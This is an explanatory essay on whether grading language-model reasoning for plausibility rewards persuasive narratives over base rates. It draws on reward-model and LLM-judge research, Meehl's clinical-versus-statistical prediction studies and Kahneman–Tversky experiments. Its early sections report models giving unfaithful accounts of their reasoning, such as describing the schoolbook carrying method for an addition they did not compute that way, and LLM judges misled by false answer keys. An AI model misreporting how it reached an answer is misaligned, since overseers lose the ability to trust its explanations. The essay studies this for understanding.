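# Does grading a model's reasoning for plausibility reward good stories over base rates?

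## What does it mean to grade a model's reasoning for plausibility?

A large language model usually writes out some working before it answers a hard question. Researchers call this text a chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain-of-thought uses the Pythagorean theorem to find the third side, calculating 25 + 144 = 169 and taking the square root to get 13 cm, and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Working in steps often improves the answer, which is the main reason developers encourage it. People and other models can also read the text and score it.

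Grading reasoning for plausibility means scoring it by how convincing the reader finds it. This differs from checking it, as a grader does by recomputing 25 + 144 in a triangle problem. The difference hardly matters there, because checking takes seconds. It matters a good deal when the chain-of-thought is an argument that a government will fall before spring, or that a patient has a rare disease. The reader then has little to go on except whether the argument sounds right, which depends partly on the argument and partly on what the reader already believed (the evaluator prior). A high grade could therefore mean that the reasoning tends to lead to accurate answers, or only that it agrees with the grader's beliefs. All the research below concerns which of these the grade reflects.

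### Who grades, and what the grades are for

Companies pay raters to compare or score model outputs, and in specialist fields the raters are experts. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, four nephrologists scored four models on nine kidney cases without knowing which model had written each response. They scored each of nine reasoning steps 0 for incorrect, 1 for reasonable but suboptimal, or 2 for correct. To give a 1, a specialist has to judge how sensible the step looks, which is a plausibility judgment. Other medical researchers use a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, such as R-IDEA. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* describes R-IDEA as a ten-point scale covering the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading one and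 the justification for the alternatives.

Expert reading is slow and chains-of-thought keep getting longer, so automated graders have taken over much of the work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these graders. Developers train a reward model on human judgments until it can output a score by itself. An LLM judge is a language model that receives instructions, often with a rubric, and returns a verdict. Both apply standards that people supplied through preferences, annotations or written criteria, so whatever made an argument convincing to those people can raise its automated grade too.

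According to *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a judge may have to say whether a whole chain of reasoning is correct, find the first wrong step, or assess one step given the earlier ones. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria into four groups: whether a step fits the facts in the question, whether it follows logically, whether the earlier steps prepare for it, and whether it helps to reach the right answer. They call the third, coherence, inherently subjective. For instance, two teams of annotators disagreed over whether an argument needs the step "A part of something is present in that something".

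Some grades are only reported as results, while others are used to select the highest-scoring of many solutions to show a user or to guide a search while the model is still working. Grades have their largest effect in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution receives a reward, and the update makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely. One common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division removes the scale of the differences between rewards, so if the solutions differ only in vividness, a grader that scores vivid solutions slightly higher changes the model as much as one that scores them much higher.

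An outcome reward depends only on a final answer that can be checked, while a process reward depends on the reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared reward models of both kinds on mathematics problems and got better results from the process version, but noted that it was unknown how well this would generalize beyond mathematics. One reason to use process rewards is that a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the reasoning behind the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) proposes using rubrics to provide that information. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an LLM judge works through a list of standard moves, known errors and exceptional insights, and ties each item to a particular step. Another reason is that developers want to train models on tasks where nobody can directly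 check the output. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies LLM judges as the source of reward for such tasks.

A process reward can be computed without grading plausibility. Yang and colleagues describe a method called Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue many times from a given step and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The method requires a known answer, but it doesn't depend on a reader's opinion.

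### Plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy

Most later work relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg took the two terms from Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and objected that researchers kept conflating them. They warned that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagined a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

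They also argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People who rate an explanation are measuring its plausibility, even if they meant to measure something else. The follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as independent of both the explanation's faithfulness and the model's correctness. This leaves room for a third property, accuracy, which is how close the answer or stated probability comes to what turns out to be true.

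Later work uses these terms slightly differently. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, links plausibility to being coherent and understandable, and adds a separate property, utility, for whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. Lee and Hockenmaier found that many authors use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps. A reader can check that from the text alone, but not faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which concerns the model's internal process.

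A model's stated reasoning can easily have some of the three properties and lack others. Barez and colleagues recount an interpretability study of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Inside the model, features that worked like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size ran alongside features for calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That description is plausible and the answer is correct, but the description is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also give an example that is both unfaithful and inaccurate, in which they add a false hint to the triangle prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. A chain-of-thought can also be faithful but wrong, if it shows the mistake that produced the model's answer.

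A correct answer can also come from a bad argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models, and the lead author settled disagreements. Both the answer and the reasoning were right in 130 solutions, and the answer was wrong in 83. The other 24 reached the right answer through reasoning that contained a real error. An outcome reward would have credited all 154 correct answers, roughly one in six of which had flawed reasoning.

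Faithfulness does not ensure accuracy either. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step in a chain-of-thought depended on earlier text other than the steps that logically support it, and counted this excess dependence as unfaithfulness. On mathematics and multi-step question answering, the model's predictions tended to be more uncertain when the final answer was more unfaithful, but unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent link with whether the answer was correct.

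Plausibility may still be a good guide to accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system decides, but people who trust the answers with more plausible highlights will do better at their task. If convincing reasoning were similarly correlated with correct answers, a plausibility grade would be a useful signal of accuracy even for wholly unfaithful text. Experiments are needed to test whether that correlation exists, and the answer may differ between kinds of problems.

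### A story and a base rate

Diagnosis shows how plausibility and accuracy could conflict. A base rate is how often something occurs in a relevant group, called the comparison class, before anyone looks at the details of the case. If 2% of a clinic's visitors have a certain condition, and a profile of symptoms and history fits 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, then a new patient who fits the profile has only about a 16% chance of having the condition.

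Out of 1,000 visitors, 20 have the condition and 18 of those fit the profile. Of the 980 who do not have it, 98 fit the profile too. That makes 116 people who fit, of whom 18 are ill. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in terms of probabilities:

P(condition | fits) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

Two chains-of-thought about this patient could reach very different probabilities. The first uses narrative reasoning, which links the details of one case into a causal story. The fatigue came first, the condition explains the fatigue, the fatigue explains the missed work, and the family history fits the diagnosis, so the chain ends at 80%. The second starts from the 2% base rate, adjusts for how much more common the profile is among the ill than among the healthy, and arrives at 15.5%.

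The usual way to compare such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating something other than p, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest probability. For the patient, p is 0.155.

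| Stated probability | Score if the patient has the condition | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the story) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2% (the base rate alone) | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| 15.5% (base rate and profile) | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

On average, the story scores worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and much worse than the base rate, which ignores the patient's details. Brier, who invented the score, would have expected the base rate to do well. His 1950 paper for weather forecasters, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, uses a scale from 0 to 2, twice the modern one for a yes-or-no event, and gives an example of ten occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who can't tell the days apart does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish the days,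 scored a better 0.19, so details are worth using when they improve on the base rate.

A reader who does not know the answer could grade either chain higher. A reader trained in probability may look for the 2% and mark the story down for leaving it out. Someone who already suspected the condition may prefer the story because it seems to explain everything about the patient, while the second chain includes little about the patient. The story also has no visible error. If the same patient had come to a specialist clinic where 30% of visitors have the condition, Bayes' rule would give about 79%, and the story's 80% would be almost exactly right. Its accuracy depends on a base rate it never mentions, so a grader who looks only at how well the story hangs together cannot tell the two clinics apart. Psychologists have argued over a similar problem in human judgment since the 1950s, when Paul Meehl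 compared clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas.

The outcome of a single case also doesn't show which forecast was better reasoned. The patient has the condition about 15.5% of the time, and in those cases the story scores 0.04 and the better-reasoned forecast scores 0.71.

### Where nobody can check the steps

Reasoning in mathematics and programming is easier to grade because a program can compare a numerical answer with a key, run code against tests, and in many cases recompute a step. Yang and colleagues place these tasks at one end of a range, with partly checkable tasks in the middle and fully open-ended writing at the other end. Forecasting and diagnosis don't fit neatly on this range. Their final answers can often be checked, but only later, when the election takes place or the biopsy comes back, and then a probability has to be compared with a single yes or no. The steps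 in between, such as "the minister has lost the party's confidence" or "the timing of the rash points to an infection", largely depend on how much weight to give the evidence, and no key lists the right weights. Because a plausibility grade is available at once, while an outcome reward has to wait for many cases to resolve, plausibility grading is most tempting where nothing else constrains the grade.

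Reasoning can be hard to grade even in physics problems with definite answers. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. Annotators also rated coherence, but about 92% of those ratings gave the same value, so the team dropped the question.

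They then gave the 237 solutions to eight LLM judges and asked each judge to flag any that contained an error. Without the correct answer, the judges averaged 0.64 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. With it, they averaged 0.80, even though the prompt included a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. The additional errors they caught were in solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, the judges showed no sign of improving.

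A further experiment varied only what the judges believed about the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges flawed solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. When the team instead gave judges a false "correct" answer alongside a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the judge placed the supposed error in an interior step of the reasoning. The judges could in principle have reworked the steps of these physics derivations, but a judge could not check a forecast about next year's election that way.

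## What did research on clinical versus statistical prediction find?

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked which of two methods is more accurate for the forecasts that professionals make about individuals, such as whether a prisoner will break the rules of parole, whether an applicant will do well in law school, or whether shock therapy will help a patient. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks over the facts of the case and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, someone puts the same facts into a formula or looks them up in a table of past cases.

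Meehl compared the accuracy of experts and formulas over many cases on narrowly defined questions. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the problem must have a small set of possible outcomes, usually yes or no, and that the expert and the formula must start from the same fixed body of information. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers beforehand.

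Clinical and statistical prediction can both use any kind of information and differ only in how they combine it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, stress that a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" or a skilled clinician's rating on a scale. People can also read a page of test scores impressionistically.

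### The Illinois parole study

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes his method. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offense and the number of associates, and sorted the men into categories on each one. A man scored 1 on a fact if his category had a lower rate of parole violation than the whole group, and 0 if it didn't. Burgess added up the unweighted points and calculated the rate of parole violation for each total. His published table covers 1,000 men. It appears to be the table that *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) describes as in use at the prison at Joliet.

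| Points (out of 21) | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Two prison psychiatrists had also marked each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. By Recht's account, the first psychiatrist was right about 85% of the men marked unlikely to violate parole and 30% of those marked likely to. The second was right about 80% and 51%. Burgess predicted success for every man with at least ten points and failure for the rest, and he was right about 86% of the predicted successes and 51% of the predicted failures. His count matched or beat each psychiatrist on both measures, and it also gave a prediction for the men they had marked uncertain. Grove and Meehl give a somewhat different account,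 in which three psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

The table adds up to about 285 violators among the 1,000 men, a base rate of 28.5%, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 71.5% of the time. Burgess's cutoff at ten points was barely better, at about 72.2%. The first psychiatrist did no better, since the men he or she singled out as bad risks violated parole at 30%, almost the same rate as the whole group.

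The count is more useful for estimating probabilities. Using the violation rate in each man's row of the table as his forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.158, compared with 0.204 for giving everyone the base rate of 28.5%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the count because Burgess used the same men's outcomes both to award the points and to calculate the rates. Grove and Meehl consider this bias negligible in such a large sample with no fitted weights.

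Illinois began using such tables in its parole work in 1933, and later checks found that they went out of date. Schuessler describes a test of a 1938 table on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Violation rates had fallen at every score, and the table's predictions were too high by about 13% on average. Lloyd Ohlin's larger study of 8,013 parolees found the same, and he devised a way to correct the table every year using the latest violations. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan also examined 22 published parole tables and found that using a table instead of the overall rate cut prediction errors by only 16% on average, so a rule can apparently do better than experts and still predict poorly.

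### From 20 studies to 136

In another early study, Sarbin (1943) asked college counselors to predict the grades of incoming students. According to Grove and Meehl, each counselor had an interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and several further test scores, and then met the student in person. Sarbin compared their predictions with those of an equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, but the equation was more accurate for men, explaining a further 8% of the variance in their grades.

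Wittman (1941) compared a scale with psychiatric staff at predicting how patients with schizophrenia would do after electroshock therapy. The staff made their predictions at a diagnostic conference. The scale combined 30 items from each patient's social history and psychiatric examination, with weights that Wittman chose by judgment from earlier research. The scale correctly predicted 90% of remissions, and the psychiatrists 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Over all 343 patients, the scale was right for about 81% and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Staff meetings also judged the outcomes, which Grove and Meehl think probably inflated the psychiatrists' score.

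Many items on Wittman's scale were as impressionistic as the observations made in a case conference. One was whether the patient's character was more "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", in the psychoanalytic terms of the time. The psychiatrists were used to making such observations, but a formula that added them up predicted outcomes much better than the psychiatrists did.

Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons by 1954. Grove and Meehl later recounted them, correcting one study that Meehl had scored as a win for the clinicians, and found that the statistical method did at least as well in every one. Meehl's book upset many clinicians and prompted much new research, which Grove and colleagues later combined in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

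"Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction: A Meta-Analysis" (Grove et al., 2000) was based on a search for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behavior. The search found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The predictions included diagnoses, responses to treatment, success in training, parole violations, violence and business bankruptcies. The meta-analysis excluded studies in which the experts and the formula made predictions about different people, and comparisons in which the experts could skip hard cases but the formula could not. No study gave the formula information that the expert lacked, and most gave the expert extra information, so the experts had an advantage overall.

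For each study, the researchers took the median difference between the methods and counted it as a clear win if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. (Recht gives the threshold as roughly five percentage points, but Grove and Meehl's own example has ten.) Their 1996 summary lists 64 studies that favored the formula, 64 that were about even and 8 that favored the expert. The full report, which Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, gives the counts as 63, 65 and 8.

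Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight exceptions would point to a field in which experts excel, but they found nothing that the eight had in common. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the experts' additional information. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well experts did against the formula. In the full report, clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the information included clinical interviews. A comparison across studies can't show why, but interviews are where an expert is most likely to pick up the personal details that make a good story.

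In nearly half of the 136 studies, clinical and statistical prediction were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl argue that these ties should count in the formula's favor because a formula is usually cheaper. That is reasonable for a clinic choosing a method, but cost is irrelevant to accuracy. On accuracy alone, the studies show that formulas are often better than clinical judgment and seldom worse.

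Other meta-analyses reached similar results. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) focused on mental health practitioners and statistically derived formulas. Recht reports that 52% of the 48 predictions they compiled favored the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favored the clinician. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, examined hiring and university admissions, where experts typically read a file, interview the applicant and form an overall impression. They found 25 samples in 17 studies and, where possible, chose comparisons in which both methods used the same information. Accuracy here is the correlation between the prediction and the later result, with 0 meaning no linear relationship and 1 perfect prediction.

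| What the methods predicted | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| College or university grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 |

Sarbin's counselors are among the samples. For the male students, the correlation was .45 for the equation and .35 for the counselors. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance each set of predictions explains, about .20 and .12, and the difference between them is the 8%.

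A formula fits the sample researchers built it on better than it will fit new applicants, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this. Under the strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. The samples are also fairly small, and the expert figure for other academic achievement comes from only 161 students. The difference for job performance is still large, even though the experts knew the jobs and organizations and often had more information about the applicants.

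### Why formulas do better

Kuncel and colleagues explain the results with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. A judge looks at several cues, such as a test score, an interview and a work history, and predicts an outcome. A researcher can use regression to find the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces the judge's predictions, and another weighted sum that best predicts the actual outcomes. Comparing the two sums shows how far the judge departs from the best use of the cues. The standard equation of the model divides the judge's accuracy into parts:

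accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues, so it measures how well the cues can predict the outcomes. G is the correlation between the judge's weighted sum and the best one. Rs measures how consistently the judge weights the cues. It is 1 if the judge applies the same weights to every case, and lower if the judge sometimes gives more weight to the interview and sometimes to the test. C measures whether the judge's departures from their own weighted sum help predict the outcome.

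Suppose Re is .60, G is .90, Rs is .80 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is then .60 × .90 × .80, or about .43, while the best weighted sum achieves .60. Some of the loss comes from imperfect weights and some from inconsistency. Inconsistency would help if it reflected insight, such as knowing which applicants' interviews deserved more attention, but C would then be well above zero. Kuncel and colleagues cite a review by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) in which C is typically zero or very small.

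This explains why a formula that models an expert's predictions usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, an odd finding that Kuncel and colleagues trace to work by Lewis Goldberg (1970). A researcher records the expert's predictions, finds the weights that best describe them, and applies those weights to every case. The formula therefore contains only the expert's own average policy. In the example above, its accuracy is G × Re, or .54, because fixing the weights removes the inconsistency and leaves everything else unchanged. The expert's adjustments for particular cases must therefore have reduced accuracy on average.

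The exact weights given to the cues matter little. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power when the weights change, provided that none of them changes sign. Grove and Meehl cite many mathematical and empirical results in which equal or even randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well. This happens because useful cues tend to correlate with one another. Take three cues on the same scale, each correlated .4 with the others. A sum that weights them 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of .97 with a sum that weights them equally, so the two put people in nearly the same order. Schuessler reports that George Vold's 1931 study of 1,192 Minnesota parole cases found a correlation of .92 between weighted and unweighted scores.

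Good weights still help. In Grove and Meehl's meta-analysis, regression weights gave the best results, and simple sums of raw scores did less well. Adding raw scores also doesn't weight tests equally if one is scored out of 800 and another out of 10.

An expert therefore needs to know which facts matter and in which direction, and people do this well. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are effective at collecting information and less effective at combining it. For example, in an admissions study by Dawes (1971), one of their 25 samples, a formula using cognitive ability, earlier achievement and the quality of the applicant's undergraduate institution correlated .40 with later academic achievement. The admissions committee's average rating, based on much the same information, correlated .19. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so its exact size is uncertain, but it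 fits the general pattern.

### The professor with the broken leg

Experts have long replied that they can see things a formula misses. Meehl himself supplied the best-known example. A table of past behavior gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday night. A clinician who knows that Glotz has just broken a leg will sensibly lower the forecast to almost zero. A statistician would be unlikely to include broken legs in the table, and many other rare facts could matter as much.

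Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things, but he answered that once a clinician turns a hunch into a definite prediction, anyone can compare it with what happens. When a clinician says a case is different, the useful information is how often clinicians have been right when they said so before. In a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the table helps only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. For example, a clinician who overrules the table for one professor with a broken leg and for three who merely seemed tired of movies will probably be less accurate than the table.

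The broken leg example is persuasive because the causal link is obvious and practically certain. Most exceptions that experts notice have a weaker connection to the outcome, such as an applicant seeming unusually determined or a prisoner speaking warmly about a new job. The near-zero values of C in the lens model suggest that such exceptions either rarely matter or mislead experts about as often as they help.

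Another old objection is that averages don't apply to individuals. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, the causes in that delinquent's own life make it certain either that he will or that he won't. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round and another with five. He will either live or die, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds. No forecaster knows all the causes, so the certainty Allport describes can't help them predict what will happen.

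Grove and Meehl acknowledge the difficulty that the same person belongs to many comparison classes with different rates, as did the patient who might have visited a general or a specialist clinic. The formula's output depends on which class its designers chose. An expert may be able to point out that the chosen class is a bad one, which is more useful than an unexplained feeling that the case is special.

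### Is the comparison rigged?

Recht accepts the empirical record but thinks that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee it. Under Meehl's rules, people with the same recorded facts should receive the same forecast. If a share q of them turn out to have the outcome, the forecast with the lowest average Brier score is q, just as 15.5% was the best forecast for the patient in the clinic. Recht shows that for any scoring function, the best forecast depends only on the rate in each group and on how the score treats errors. If the future resembles the past, past rates are a good estimate of q, and a forecaster can hardly do better than to count past outcomes. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people agree to judge forecasts by an average score, the choice of score settles which method is best.

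The argument explains why some statistical rule will be hard to beat, but it doesn't make the studies' results inevitable. Nobody knows q beforehand. Burgess gave every fact the same weight and Wittman chose weights by judgment, and neither method was guaranteed to come close to the best possible forecast. More importantly, the proof assumes that both sides have the same information, while in most of Grove and Meehl's studies the experts had more. Additional facts divide people into finer groups with more informative rates, so a person who used them well could have beaten the formula. The experts rarely did, which is an empirical finding about how people combine information.

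Past rates can also stop being a good guide, as the Illinois parole tables did. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about hiring, because the components of job performance have been stable and weighted sums still work with imperfect weights. These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate ranking people from estimating probabilities. When violation rates in Illinois fell at every score, men with few points could still have been worse risks than men with many, but it would have been wrong to say that a particular man had a 44% chance of violating parole. Sometimes the ranking fails too. Schuessler describes a study of federal prisoners by Barkev Sanders in which violation rates rose steadily with risk scores in one sample but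 followed an erratic pattern among men released over the next six months.

Recht's larger concern is what an average score leaves out. A doctor or judge may properly care about how a decision affects the person in front of them in ways no score records, and relying too heavily on formulas may erode professional skill. These are good reasons to be careful about letting a formula make decisions. They are weaker objections to measuring accuracy with average scores, because a method that is accurate only in cases chosen afterwards is not much use to anyone who needs a forecast.

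### From predictions to graded explanations

All these studies compared predictions with outcomes. None included readers' grades of the experts' explanations, so they cannot show whether convincing explanations came with accurate predictions. A counselor who overestimated a student's grades might have written a persuasive account of the student's promise or a feeble one. Selecting the predictions with the best explanations might have made the experts more accurate or less.

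Group discussion is the closest thing in this literature to a check on plausibility, because experts can challenge one another's reasons. Wittman's psychiatrists made their predictions at a conference and did far worse than the scale. In a study by Feltham (1988), one of those that Kuncel and colleagues include, assessors jointly judged each candidate. Their judgments correlated .16 with later job performance, while an unweighted sum of the assessment exercises correlated .28. Even after discussion, neither group predicted as well as a formula. Discussion may still have improved on what the members would have predicted alone, but neither comparison tests that.

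The research applies more directly to grading itself. A grader who gives a chain-of-thought a single overall mark informally combines several observations, such as whether the steps follow, whether the evidence is relevant and whether the conclusion seems likely. If the mark is supposed to indicate whether the answer is correct, it is a clinical prediction with two possible outcomes, the kind of problem Meehl studied. The findings suggest that a fixed formula using the same observations would predict correctness at least as well in most settings, and that hiring more experienced graders would not remove the difference. This is an extrapolation, since the studies concerned predictions about people and businesses rather than arguments. Any formula for scoring written rationales would need its own test against outcomes.

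Inconsistency, one of the main human weaknesses in the lens model, may be less of a problem for an automated grader, because a reward model with fixed parameters gives the same text the same score every time. Its weights can still be wrong, though. If training has led it to weight vivid detail more heavily than a base rate, it will do so consistently. Burgess's points had the advantage of coming from records of what parolees had done. A grader trained on people's opinions of reasoning has no such connection to outcomes unless those opinions happen to correlate with accuracy.

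Meehl's conditions also exclude much of what a chain-of-thought does. A formula can estimate the chance that a patient has a particular disease, but someone first has to suggest the disease, and Meehl left that open-ended work to experts. A forecast about whether a government will fall has a yes-or-no answer, but no fixed list of facts and perhaps only a few comparable cases. Written reasoning may be most valuable on problems like these, for proposing possibilities or finding a better comparison class. The studies of parole boards and admissions committees provide almost no evidence about how well anyone does this, or whether a reader can tell when it is done well.

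## When is a fitting story more convincing than a base rate?

Meehl and his successors studied how accurate experts' predictions were, but not what makes a prediction convincing. Other psychologists took up that question in the 1970s. In a typical experiment, researchers gave people a description of one person and a statistic about the group that person came from. They varied the statistic to see whether people's judgments changed with it.

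### Engineers and lawyers

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973). Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short sketch of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

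Nobody knows exactly how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering, but the design makes this unnecessary. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

odds after reading the sketch = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sketch would fit an engineer than a lawyer. It is the same for both groups of readers, so their answers should differ only because of the starting odds. The odds of an engineer were 70/30 for one group and 30/70 for the other, so the first group's odds were 5.44 times the second group's. If people told of 30 engineers gave a sketch a 50% chance of describing an engineer, people told of 70 should have given it about 84%. The actual averages over the five sketches were 50% and 55%.

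One sketch was written to be uninformative. It described Dick, a well-liked married man of 30 with high ability and motivation, which is no more typical of engineers than of lawyers. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the right answers for the two groups were 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both was 50%. When participants were asked about a man they knew nothing about, the medians were 30% and 70%. People evidently understood the base rate but set it aside once they had a description of the person.

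Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how likely an outcome is by how well it fits the description, a shortcut they called representativeness. They tested this with a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and intelligent student with little sympathy for others and a taste for corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, and 114 psychology graduate students ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings had a correlation of .97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students made these predictions despite having little trust in the sketch, which supposedly came from projective personality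 tests. Their median guess was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time.

In other studies, participants read counselors' descriptions of college freshmen. Some rated how impressive each description was compared with those of the rest of the class, while others predicted where the student's grades would rank at the end of the year. The predictions were about as extreme as the ratings. They should have been closer to the middle, because a good impression in an interview is an unreliable guide to a year of grades. Officers on an Israeli Army selection board made the same mistake when they predicted candidates' final grades at officer school. Their predictions were spread as widely as the actual grades, except that they included too few failures. The officers knew that earlier research had found a correlation of only .20 to .40 between such predictions and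 actual results. With correlations that low, the best predictions would have varied only 20% to 40% as much as the grades did.

These people were asked for a forecast and gave their impression of the description instead. A reader who has to grade an argument could easily do the same, especially if the argument is consistent. Kahneman and Tversky point out that people are more confident when all the information agrees, even though agreement can be a sign that the information is redundant. Suppose two test scores each correlate .40 with later performance and correlate ρ with each other. The best combination of the two then has a correlation with performance of:

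.40 × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If two tests each correlate .40 with an outcome, their combined correlation with it is .57 when the tests are unrelated to each other. When the tests correlate .80 with each other, the combined figure is only .42, hardly better than one test alone. But scores from the correlated tests will usually agree, and a forecaster will feel surer of a prediction based on them.

### Why added detail is convincing

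A detail can make a story more convincing even when it must make the story less probable. Two things can't happen together more often than one of them happens, so:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) ≤ P(B)

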